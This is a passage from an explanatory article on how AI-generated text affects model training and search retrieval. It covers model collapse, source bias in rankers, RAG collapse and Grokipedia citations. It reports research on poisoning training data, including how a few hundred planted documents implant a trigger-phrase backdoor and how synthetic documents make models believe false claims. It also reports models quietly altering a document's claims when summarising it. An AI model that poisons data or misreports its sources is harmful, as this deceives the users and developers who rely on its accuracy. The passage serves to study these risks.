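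The team then aimed new exercises at the model's weaknesses and had a stronger outside model check the answers. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model's average on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human-written data. The gain is modest, and it comes from tests where a checker can establish the right answer. Checking a factual claim, such as who founded a village school in 1911, requires a reliable source. If the checker relies on another language model's memory instead, the two may share the same error.

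### Deliberate use in current training

Many developers add AI-generated text to their training data on purpose. In October 2025, Meta researchers published *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which they trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. The paper compares ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbooks that a model had written.

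Training a model only on rephrased web pages was no faster than training it on ordinary ones. But when the amount of training data was large, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times faster. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text alone gave clearly worse results on many subjects, especially with little data. Generating the text with a model much larger than about 8 billion weights did not reliably make it better training data.

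These results show that AI-generated text doesn't always harm a model. However, the study didn't test repeated generations, and rephrasing is a favourable case because every rephrased page takes its content from an existing web page. The study also measured how well the models predicted text, which is a poor test of whether they learned individual facts. A model that learns the wrong year for a treaty from a rephrased page still predicts almost every other word as well as before.

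### What happens to one false fact

Collapse theory describes the whole range of a model's output, but someone responsible for a system's reliability often has to deal with a single claim. Suppose 30 pages give the date of a minor battle, 20 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly. A model that reproduces these proportions writes the wrong date a third of the time. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the wrong date's share rises and falls at random until eventually only one date is left.

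Shumailov and colleagues note that an outcome's chance of being the only one left equals its original share. The wrong date, which starts with a one-third share, therefore has a one-in-three chance of being the only date left. Random sampling is as likely to remove a rare error as a rare truth.

The outcome changes when a model always gives its most probable answer, as many systems roughly do for factual questions. The correct date then goes from two thirds of the pages to all of the answers in one step. If 20 pages had been wrong, the wrong date would have appeared in every answer just as quickly, so this process helps only when the majority is right. With the Shannon paper described earlier, hardly any page contradicted the fabrication, so there was no true version to preserve.

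Language models can also introduce new errors. A model writes one fragment at a time and normally cannot go back. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains that once a model has written a wrong name or number, it continues from that mistake, which can produce a coherent but false story. The next model then learns from fluent text whose style gives no sign of the error.

In a medical test, this kind of damage made answers less factually accurate. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research. Each generation trained on the previous one's answers, while a control group trained on the original human data every time. Over the generations, the answers matched the correct diseases and chemicals less well, and the research passages supported fewer of them. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting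 AI-generated training data, describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where the text stayed fluent but became less accurate. Most of these experiments replaced the original data with model output, so they show which abilities decline first but do not predict how fast a commercial model would lose them.

A model's output can also become stable without being correct. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simple networks that learn from one another's output and converge on a stable, well-structured set of data. This result is more hopeful than collapse, but only a comparison with outside evidence could distinguish a stable error from a fact.

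The mathematical guarantees mentioned above concern average error, so they don't rule out the loss of rare facts. If a model forgets everything about a town that accounts for a millionth of its training data, the average hardly changes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists changes that tend to appear before the average moves much: fewer distinct phrases, more probability on the most common words, and worse performance on rare names. A developer who wants to catch the loss of obscure facts therefore needs to test for them separately.

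### Wikipedias in small languages

The share of AI-generated text across the whole web, about a quarter of pages, is also a poor guide to the share within a particular subject or language. For a particular claim, the relevant share is that among the pages that discuss it. In some small languages, Wikipedia is among the largest collections of text online.

In September 2025, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reported that machine translation had swamped many smaller Wikipedia editions. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had published nearly all the articles, one of which gave Canada's population as 41. When Kenneth Wehr took over that edition, he began by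 deleting almost everything.

The loop works like this:

1. A translation program learns a language from the little text available, often including Wikipedia.
2. Someone who does not speak the language uses the program to create articles, and cannot see the mistakes.
3. Few fluent speakers edit the site, so the mistakes stay.
4. Developers collect the articles as examples of the language and train the next program on them.

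This loop spreads both factual errors and language errors. A wrong population figure is easy to check against another language's Wikipedia. Wrong grammar or an invented word is harder to catch, because it damages the model's knowledge of the language itself and only a fluent speaker can recognise it. Language errors are also likely to be systematic. If everyone uses the same program, its most common mistakes recur across their articles, so adding more articles does not average them out.

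According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*, MinT, the translation tool that Wikimedia launched in 2023, covers more than 70 languages that the other services available to Wikipedia's translators do not. In those languages, translators have no other service's output to compare with MinT's. Translation tools can add many articles without lowering quality if an edition has enough editors to correct the drafts. Small editions need the extra text most, but they have the fewest people to check it.

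The formula from *Strong Model Collapse* gives a rough idea of when deletion makes sense. If half of a collection is machine-translated, deleting that half removes the permanent error, c²/4, but doubles the ordinary error from having too little data. Deletion therefore helps only if c²/4 is larger than the ordinary error of the full collection. English has so much text that the ordinary error is tiny, and even mildly flawed text may not be worth keeping. For a language with a few thousand articles, flawed text might still improve a model if the flaws are small. An article that says 41 people live in Canada, in sentences no Greenlander would write, is unlikely to meet that condition.

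To find out whether unapproved Wikipedia articles harm translation in a real small language, researchers could train one translation program on all the articles and another on only those that fluent speakers have approved, then ask speakers to judge the results. Nobody has run this experiment. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø who has warned about badly run Wikipedia editions for years, expects their flaws to show up in AI models for these languages.

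## Teaching a model which sources to believe

A developer who cannot check every page or delete every doubtful one can still try to make a model learn more from reliable text than unreliable text. Training does not do this by default, because it rewards the model for predicting a page's words whether or not the page is accurate.

### Why prediction does not reward truth

Suppose 60% of the pages that mention a bridge's opening give the correct year, and 40% give the same wrong one. At each page, the training software penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the year printed there. If the model gives the wrong year a probability of w, then

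**average penalty = −0.4 × ln(w) − 0.6 × ln(1 − w)**

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when w is 0.4. A model that gave the wrong year a probability of only 0.1 would be more accurate, but its penalty would be 0.98, so training would push it back towards the proportions in the data.

Models often do better than these proportions, perhaps because correct answers agree with one another while errors tend to differ. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely copied these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights put 59% on the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed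 one false rule, the 86-million-weight model also showed no preference, putting 49% on the correct solution.

Krestnikov tried and failed, in two experiments, to confirm the natural explanation, which is that a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as a true one, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. Models also slightly favoured the true rule over one false rule of a different kind. In models with up to 3 billion weights, the share of correct answers fell from about 55% to 43% when the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern that the model could learn.

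The models were small and the maths problems were artificial, but the result agrees with the research on model collapse: errors that many pages share, such as a mistake copied from one AI model, are harder to remove than random ones.

### How a model can still learn to track truth

False statements tend to appear together, so tracking truth helps a model predict text. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in news articles whose events annotators had labelled as true or false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events would be false in about 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This evidence is indirect, because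 an article can correctly report that an event did not happen.

The researchers then trained a very simple model on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The model first memorised individual facts, then developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. It became more confident about the second statement when the first was true. In the ideal case, the signal saves one bit of information per pair when half the pairs are false, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are. So a model gains little from tracking truth if nearly all its training text is true.

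In this experiment, "true" meant the answer that appeared most often for each subject. The signal therefore measures agreement with the rest of the training data, and a false answer would count as true if it were the most common one for its subject.

The ability also comes and goes during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of two open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points in training. Each copy was given examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, then tested on surprising ones, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models swung between picking what was true and picking what sounded true. On an arithmetic test designed to reveal similar swings, the larger OLMo3 model's score fell from 81% to zero and recovered to 82% while it read about 40 billion word fragments,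 a small part of its training. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable, so a developer who watched only those would not have noticed the swings.

### Filtering out bad pages

The developer first chooses which pages to keep. Most filters start by using lists of blocked addresses to remove spam and pornography, and simple rules to remove pages that repeat themselves or have few complete sentences. A classifier then scores the remaining pages. The classifier behind DCLM, an open collection of training text, learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from well-explained answers, many of them from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The one behind FineWeb-Edu, another open collection, predicts how a language model would grade a page's educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.

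Both scores depend on a page's subject and style. If someone changes 1847 to 1874 in a clear article about a lighthouse, neither score will change much, because the classifier has nothing to compare the date with. A fluent hallucination passes for the same reason, and AI-generated text may have an advantage, since it tends to be tidy and explanatory. A misspelled forum post that corrects the lighthouse article could easily score too low to be included.

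A list of trusted sites would come closer to measuring reliability. But someone has to assess every site on it, and a strict list would exclude most of the small sites where obscure facts appear.

Filtering is still worthwhile, partly because junk text leaves a model with less capacity for useful facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that when seven-eighths of the training mixture was junk consisting of random facts, models stored far less of the useful text unless training went on much longer. Adding a special symbol to the useful text reduced this loss. With the symbol, models trained on each useful fact 300 times stored as much as models trained on it 100 times with no junk. The models learned from the data alone that the text beside the symbol was worth storing.

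### Attaching the source to the text

A web address could serve as such a symbol, and most collections of web text already record one for each page. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address in front of each text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one.

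A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion word fragments, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training on the same text gave 55.7% and needed 240 billion fragments to reach 56.7%. Users could also steer the finished model by putting a web address before each question. On a common-sense test, the address of the trivia site factmonster.com raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped.

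There is only weak evidence that the model had learned which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, the main benefit turned out to come from grouping texts by source. Only one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, is about common misconceptions. The score on it rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training reached 37.8% with either more text or stricter filtering. The researchers trained each model only once, so the 0.7-point difference means little.

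Later work found limits to the method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels speed up training but coarse ones make no noticeable difference. Combining the address with a detailed quality score helped early in training, but the final model was about as good as one trained without labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels became worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text they had been given. The same problem may arise when someone asks a chatbot a brief question, which has no address attached.

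Source labels can also address the loss of provenance. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives each training document its own identifier and teaches the model to give an identifier with its answer. The researchers taught this skill with one set of documents and tested it on others, to see whether the model could name sources it had never practised naming. The identifier is itself a prediction, so someone still has to check that the document supports the answer.

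### Learning from a source's record

Unlike the experiments above, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model learns less from a source that has been wrong before. The test had two stages and used a model with 2.8 billion weights.

1. The model trained on questions and answers about famous people under made-up names, and on statements that linked each made-up name to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings. One string always marked correct links, and the other always marked wrong ones. The model could discover this only by comparing the statements with the answers, for example one that gave xyz's occupation as queen.
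2. The model then trained on new statements that began with the same two strings. This time all the links were correct, and there were no questions or answers to compare them with.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better when the statement had carried the string with the good record. The second stage did not reward this difference. The first stage had changed how the model learned, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

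The effect was small but clear across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It weakened when the strings became less reliable, and it disappeared when the person's name came before the made-up name. Oddly, when the researchers asked directly who "xyz" was, the model did better on statements with a completely new string than on those with the trusted string, and they could not explain why.

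In more realistic documents, apparent credibility hardly mattered. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on AI-generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treated the same false claim as true. They then rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all. The models adopted the false claim equally well from each version. Replacing technical language with everyday language did make them adopt it less on some tests.

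The two results are probably compatible. A random string that appears only beside true claims is a perfect signal, while a famous university's name appears on the web beside both true and false ones. If this explains the difference, a developer who wants a model to use a source's record has to supply a much cleaner signal than the web does.

### Labelling text as false

A developer could also keep false text but label it as false. Slocum and colleagues tried this with the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.3. They began every training document with a warning that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts.

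The warnings made little or no difference for plausible claims, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. They reduced the effect only for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The models could recognise the warnings, and they easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but training on the text did not make them use that ability.

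The training objective probably explains this. The short warning is one sentence, while each document has about 500 word fragments. Learning the false claim helps the model predict many of those fragments, which are the same with or without the warning. Bing dropped Griffin's disclaimer when it retrieved the Shannon page, but the disclaimer might not have helped much in training either.

In another experiment, however, the team trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When later questioned without that instruction, the model did not repeat the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned the content as part of a role, separate from its normal way of answering. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document made the model less likely to repeat the claim but did not prevent it from doing so.

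These were extreme conditions, with 40,000 documents about a single claim, all written as if the claim were true. Ordinary fact-checks argue against the claim throughout, so training on them may affect a model differently.

A claim in the training data also affects a model more deeply than the same claim in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered in a model's internal calculations. These words registered strongly when a false claim appeared only in the prompt. After the model had trained on documents asserting the claim, they no longer registered strongly for that claim, though they still did for other false claims.

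The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document was preceded by a tag containing the claim. With 10,000 claims in training, the model treated new false claims in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. The internal signs of falsity also largely disappeared. So training can teach a model to trust an unreliable marker.

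### How much false text it takes

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one in every 100,000 word fragments (0.001%) in The Pile, an open training collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to spread medical errors, but they scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained on the original.

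The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships. The accuracy scores they report imply that about a fifth of the flagged content was harmless.

A larger training collection does not always protect a model from false pages, even though the same number of them makes up a smaller share of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that, for one kind of manipulation, as few as 250 planted documents worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much text. Those documents were only 0.00016% of the larger model's training text, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study. A hundred documents did not work reliably on any model.

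The planted documents, however, taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, not to believe something false. Hardly anything else in the training data would have taught the models how to respond to that phrase, whereas a wrong date for a famous battle has to compete with thousands of correct pages. The invented Shannon paper also had almost no competition, so a few hundred pages might be enough for a fabrication like that, though none of these studies tested this directly. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

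Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to make a model believe a specific false claim, and more for the least plausible claims. But they were training a finished model further, and the documents made up half of the text in that stage. We therefore cannot use their figure to estimate how many web pages would mislead a model during its original training.

Their other results are more useful for judging the risk from the web. Larger models were no more resistant to the false claims than smaller ones, and on some tests they learned them more readily. Models that learned a claim only from English documents also repeated it when answering in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

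The variety of the documents also mattered. When they were all paraphrases of a single text, the model repeated the false claim in response to direct questions, but when they were of many kinds, it also used the claim in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned the wrong temperature for baking cakes could build it into the code for a smart oven. Consistency between documents mattered much more than realism. AI-generated pages can easily be both consistent and varied, because one mistaken answer can become a blog post, a buying guide and a list of frequently asked questions.

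### What later training adds

After the original training, developers train a model further on example conversations and graded answers. In this stage, called post-training, they can reward accuracy directly when the grader knows the right answer. They can also set rules about sources. Anthropic, for instance, asks Claude in its published constitution to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites.

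A model can follow such a rule only when the source is visible, as with a page in the prompt. There is evidence that models weigh credibility in such cases. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims and found that they favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, although repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference.

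Asking a model to reconsider does much less to correct false claims it learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the models gave the false answer only slightly less often. In a separate test, a model that reasons at length before answering switched between the true and false answers in at most 10% of cases, and for plausible claims it usually switched from true to false.

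Post-training can also make a model too ready to correct its sources. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how models trained to behave well can alter a document's claims when they are supposed to report them. A model may change "proved" to "claims", insert a word such as "debunked", or summarise the document accurately and then add a correction. An added correction lets the reader see both the document's claim and the model's objection, but a changed verb hides the disagreement. If the document was right and the model's training data was wrong, such a summary spreads the error without showing that the source contradicts it.

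## Choosing pages at the moment of answering

Developers have more control over retrieval than over training, because they can change how a search tool picks pages without retraining the model. But AI-generated pages can gain an advantage at every step, from ranking to citation.

### From query to citation

Many systems rank pages twice before writing an answer. A fast ranker first scores the pages in the index for relevance to the query. A slower, more thorough reranker then compares the best hundred or so with the query and reorders them. The system cuts the top pages into passages and gives the model perhaps ten of those passages to write from and cite.

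A keyword ranker looks for the words of the query. BM25, the standard formula, gives a page a higher score if it contains those words often, and rare words count for more than common ones. A neural ranker tries to compare meanings. It turns the query and each passage into lists of several hundred numbers, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

**score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ**

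Training adjusts the lists so that a query paired with a passage that answers it gets a high score, even if the two share no words. Neither kind of score depends on whether the page is true.

### Source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, coined the term "source bias" for the tendency of search systems to rank AI-generated text above human text with the same content. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Human judges compared a sample of 100 pairs and found the two versions equally relevant to the query in 99 of them. The search systems also did about as well when they searched only the rewrites as when they searched only the human texts.

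The researchers then mixed the two versions and ran 300 queries on the abstracts. Contriever, a neural ranker, put a relevant AI version first for 31% of the queries and a relevant human version first for 24%. BM25 put the AI version first less often than the human version, for 21% of the queries versus 27%. But when a neural reranker, monoT5, reordered BM25's first 100 results, the AI version came first for 40% of the queries and the human version for 20%.

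BM25 may have favoured the human versions because people also wrote the queries, and rewriting replaces some of the words people use. But BM25 ranked each version first equally often when ChatGPT did the rewriting, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword rankers' preferences vary.

### Does predictable text score as relevant?

AI-generated text is usually more predictable than human text, so its perplexity is lower. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that this causes source bias. Many neural rankers are language models that were first trained to fill in missing words and then trained to rank. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the two tasks push a model in the same direction, so that more predictable text also gets a higher relevance score. If so, using a better language model makes a ranker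 better but also more biased.

In a test of this, Llama 2 rewrote the same documents at different levels of randomness. The less random versions had lower perplexity, and a neural ranker gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

A second test compared human documents with their AI versions, in effect dividing the gap in average relevance score by the gap in average perplexity. In 10 of 18 combinations of ranker and collection, the result supported the theory and was statistically significant. However, this calculation attributes the whole gap in relevance to predictability, so it would give the same result if rankers preferred AI text for some other reason.

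### How training teaches the bias

Two studies from 2026 suggest that rankers' bias toward AI text comes from the examples they are trained on. Many rankers train on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested rankers before and after this training. Before it, Contriever ranked human abstracts first for 28% of queries and the AI versions first for 23%. Dai and colleagues had tested the version after training, which tended to rank AI text higher.

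After training on human-written Wikipedia passages, Contriever ranked the human version first for 42% of queries and the AI version first for 15%. After training on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, it ranked the human version first for 22% and the AI version first for 37%. A developer who trains a ranker on recent web pages without checking whether AI wrote them could therefore strengthen its preference for AI text, and the next ranker might learn from the pages this one promoted.

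Xion and Nejdl also checked the predictability theory by measuring predictability with the ranker's own network. The more predictable version in each pair got the higher score about half the time, as it would by chance, and in only 42% of pairs for Contriever on the abstracts.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 13 neural rankers on 14 collections. The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, though nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards AI text.

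Their explanation is that the passages people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. AI-generated text differs from human text in the same two ways. A ranker that learns these features as signs of relevance will therefore also favor AI text.

Fluency is probably only one of many small cues. Huang and colleagues found correlations of just −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-passage pairs. This fits Xion and Nejdl's negative result better than it fits the original theory.

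All these studies used research rankers and AI copies of existing texts. Large commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links from other sites, and their operators publish few details, so outsiders don't know how large the bias is there. If it exists, it mainly makes information harder to trace to its source, because an AI copy with the same facts ranks above the human-written original and may not name it.

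### Which passage gets through

Selecting passages can introduce further errors. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that neural rankers favour short texts, matches near the beginning, repeated names and the literal words of the query. When given a text that contained the answer and an artificial text that combined these features but lacked the answer, the rankers chose the one with the answer less than 10% of the time.

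A person can write a page with the question as its heading and a direct reply underneath, but a language model can produce thousands of them. A long report with the relevant figure on page 40 is at a disadvantage against these short pages, even if they all took the figure from it.

### Retrieval collapse

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens to search results as AI-generated pages accumulate. They describe a two-stage "retrieval collapse" in which AI-generated pages first crowd out other pages in the results, and low-quality or misleading pages then get in.

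The researchers took 1,000 queries with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each from Google. In the first scenario, they had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write as a search-marketing specialist. It combined a random selection of the ten pages into a new article and added distinctive keywords. The researchers added one such article per query in each of 20 rounds, so each query ended up with ten original pages and 20 synthetic ones.

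The second scenario used misleading pages. The model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and figures with plausible but wrong ones. In both scenarios, the researchers compared two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano.

| AI share of all pages | Useful AI pages, BM25 | Useful AI pages, model ranker | Misleading AI pages, BM25 | Misleading AI pages, model ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
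| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

*AI-generated share of the top ten results in each scenario.*

The middle row is the easiest to interpret. With ten original pages and ten useful AI pages, a random choice would give 50% AI pages, but BM25 gave 68% and the model ranker 76%. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, BM25 had ranked human text slightly higher. It probably ranked AI pages higher here because the prompt had called for the kind of rare words that BM25 scores highly.

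Answers stayed about as accurate even though most of their sources became AI-generated. With BM25, accuracy fell slightly from 68.2% to 67.7%, and 87% of the cited pages were AI-generated by the end. With the model ranker, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%.

One reason is that the synthetic pages were correct 66.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the originals they drew on. An article that combines several pages can include an answer that some of them lack. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged correctness against MS MARCO's reference answers, so some of the "incorrect" pages may not have addressed the question. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have seen no problem, or even a small improvement.

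The harm in this scenario is to variety and provenance. The 20 synthetic pages per query added no new observations to the 10 original ones, even though 30 pages look like more evidence than 10. The simulation doesn't show how errors build up over generations, because every synthetic article drew on original pages rather than other synthetic ones.

In the second scenario, misleading pages made up about a fifth of BM25's results, far less than their share of the pool. The model ranker blocked nearly all of the misleading pages. The answering model also filtered them, since they never made up more than 0.5% of its citations.

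Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the misleading pages, but it could be mostly chance. With the model ranker, which let in almost no misleading pages, accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% from round to round.

These misleading pages were also fairly easy to reject. The model wrote them as clickbait, without any real source, and 38.4% of them still counted as correct. A harder test would use the well-sourced articles from the first scenario with one fact changed in each. The study did not include this test, so the model ranker may not do as well on careful forgeries or honest mistakes.

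### RAG collapse

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, examined what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. One of their questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site for live video.) A single round went as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 received six web pages and answered the question ten times. Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two.
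2. The software took one answer, removed its citations and had the model expand it into an online article without changing the answer.
3. This article replaced one of the six pages.
4. GPT-5.2 answered the question ten more times, using the five remaining pages and its own article.

If the chosen answer happened to include xQc but leave out Squeezie, the new article made xQc more likely to appear next time and Squeezie less likely. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, was in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained, much as different faces remain with the die described earlier.

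Druck and Smith tested three versions of this loop. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the model ChatGPT used at the time, on 101 questions comparing things such as products or restaurants and 57 general advice questions.

| Simulation | What changes in each round | Comparison questions collapsed | Advice questions collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | The model's own articles replace every page | 88% | 91% |
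| Replace One | One such article replaces one original page | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One such article joins the pool, and a search picks ten passages | 77% | 75% |

Across all the experiments, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse, while about 8% already met the definition of collapse at the start. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. As a control, the researchers ran the loop without adding the model's own articles, and the answers did not collapse.

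Collapse here means that the answers became the same, whether or not they were true. A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same set of things, and an advice question when the answers in every pair the researchers sampled were paraphrases of each other. They excluded factual questions because ten identical answers may all be correct. The results are therefore evidence of a loss of variety, but they don't measure how often a false date or an invented paper would come to dominate the answers.

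Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the agency that sells advice on search visibility, and "best of" questions are the ones its clients care about. The researchers have published their raw data. The simulations also leave out new pages by other people, which would compete with the model's articles on the real web.

### Why one article has so much influence

In Replace One, the share of comparison questions with identical answers rose from 3% to 23% with only the model's first article included. It rose to 29% when the model's articles replaced all the pages at once.

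When answering, the model cited its own articles 39% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Its own articles had an advantage because each was an expanded answer to the exact question. Druck and Smith therefore compared only pages that GPT-5.2 had given full marks for relevance, organisation and directness. The model still cited 38% of its own articles, compared with 13% of the original pages.

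In a statistical analysis that controlled for eight measures of quality, a page's citation rate was 26 percentage points higher if the page was the answering model's own work, but no higher just because it was AI-generated. So a ranker may favour AI text in general, but the model that writes the answer seems to favour text based on its own answers. It could be responding to the style or to the content. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model an article in its own style with a different answer, or an article by a competitor's model.

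Questions with more varied answers at the start were less likely to collapse. Even so, names that appeared in all ten original answers disappeared by the end about 7% to 10% of the time.

### How many cited pages are AI-generated

Druck and Smith also checked the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. In January 2026, GPTZero classified 38.9% of them as AI-generated or mixed, and in June it classified 42.7% that way. The June share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for advice questions.

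These figures are far above the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos found for ChatGPT. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the gap. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment, on which newspapers, public bodies and universities publish a lot. Companies, by contrast, have a strong incentive to mass-produce pages about the best mattress or accounting software. The two studies also used different detectors, with the errors described earlier, and Druck and Smith counted mixed texts. The AI-generated share of a chatbot's sources varies, so a developer has to measure it for the questions that users ask.

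Nobody knows how many of these cited pages began as the same chatbot's answers. Pages of this kind drove the collapse in the simulations. Druck and Smith do not claim that RAG collapse is already happening on the web.

### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, is a useful current example because its text is known to be AI-generated. The Guardian gave GPT-5.2 more than a dozen prompts and found nine citations of Grokipedia, according to Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, ChatGPT cited it for claims about the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and in answers to questions about the British historian Richard Evans. It did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered subjects such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic. OpenAI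 replied that the model draws on many public sources and that safety filters limit harmful links.

One would expect ranking to produce this pattern. An article about HIV competes with thousands of strong pages, while one about the pay of an Iranian militia may compete with almost none. Grokipedia's site map now lists 5.9 million pages, so it covers many obscure subjects.

Grokipedia's overall share of AI citations is small. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, counted 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). That is about 70 to one. But if Grokipedia's citations are concentrated on subjects with few other sources, this ratio understates its influence on those subjects.

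An AI-written source can still be useful. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also found that AI is good at finding details in remote parts of the web. A chatbot could use such a page to find the original document and cite that instead. Citing Grokipedia itself adds another step at which a language model may have changed the claim.

Corrections are harder on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia because readers can only request changes, as Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* points out. Techdirt, a technology blog, reported in August 2026 that Lawfare, a publication on law and security, had found Grokipedia's review of edits stalled since April. A request to add SpaceX's 12 June stock market launch was still waiting. Chatbots could still retrieve the outdated pages during this time. Updates have since resumed, according to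 the Russian news report *Grok has resumed checking articles in Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia* (Monakhova, 2026).

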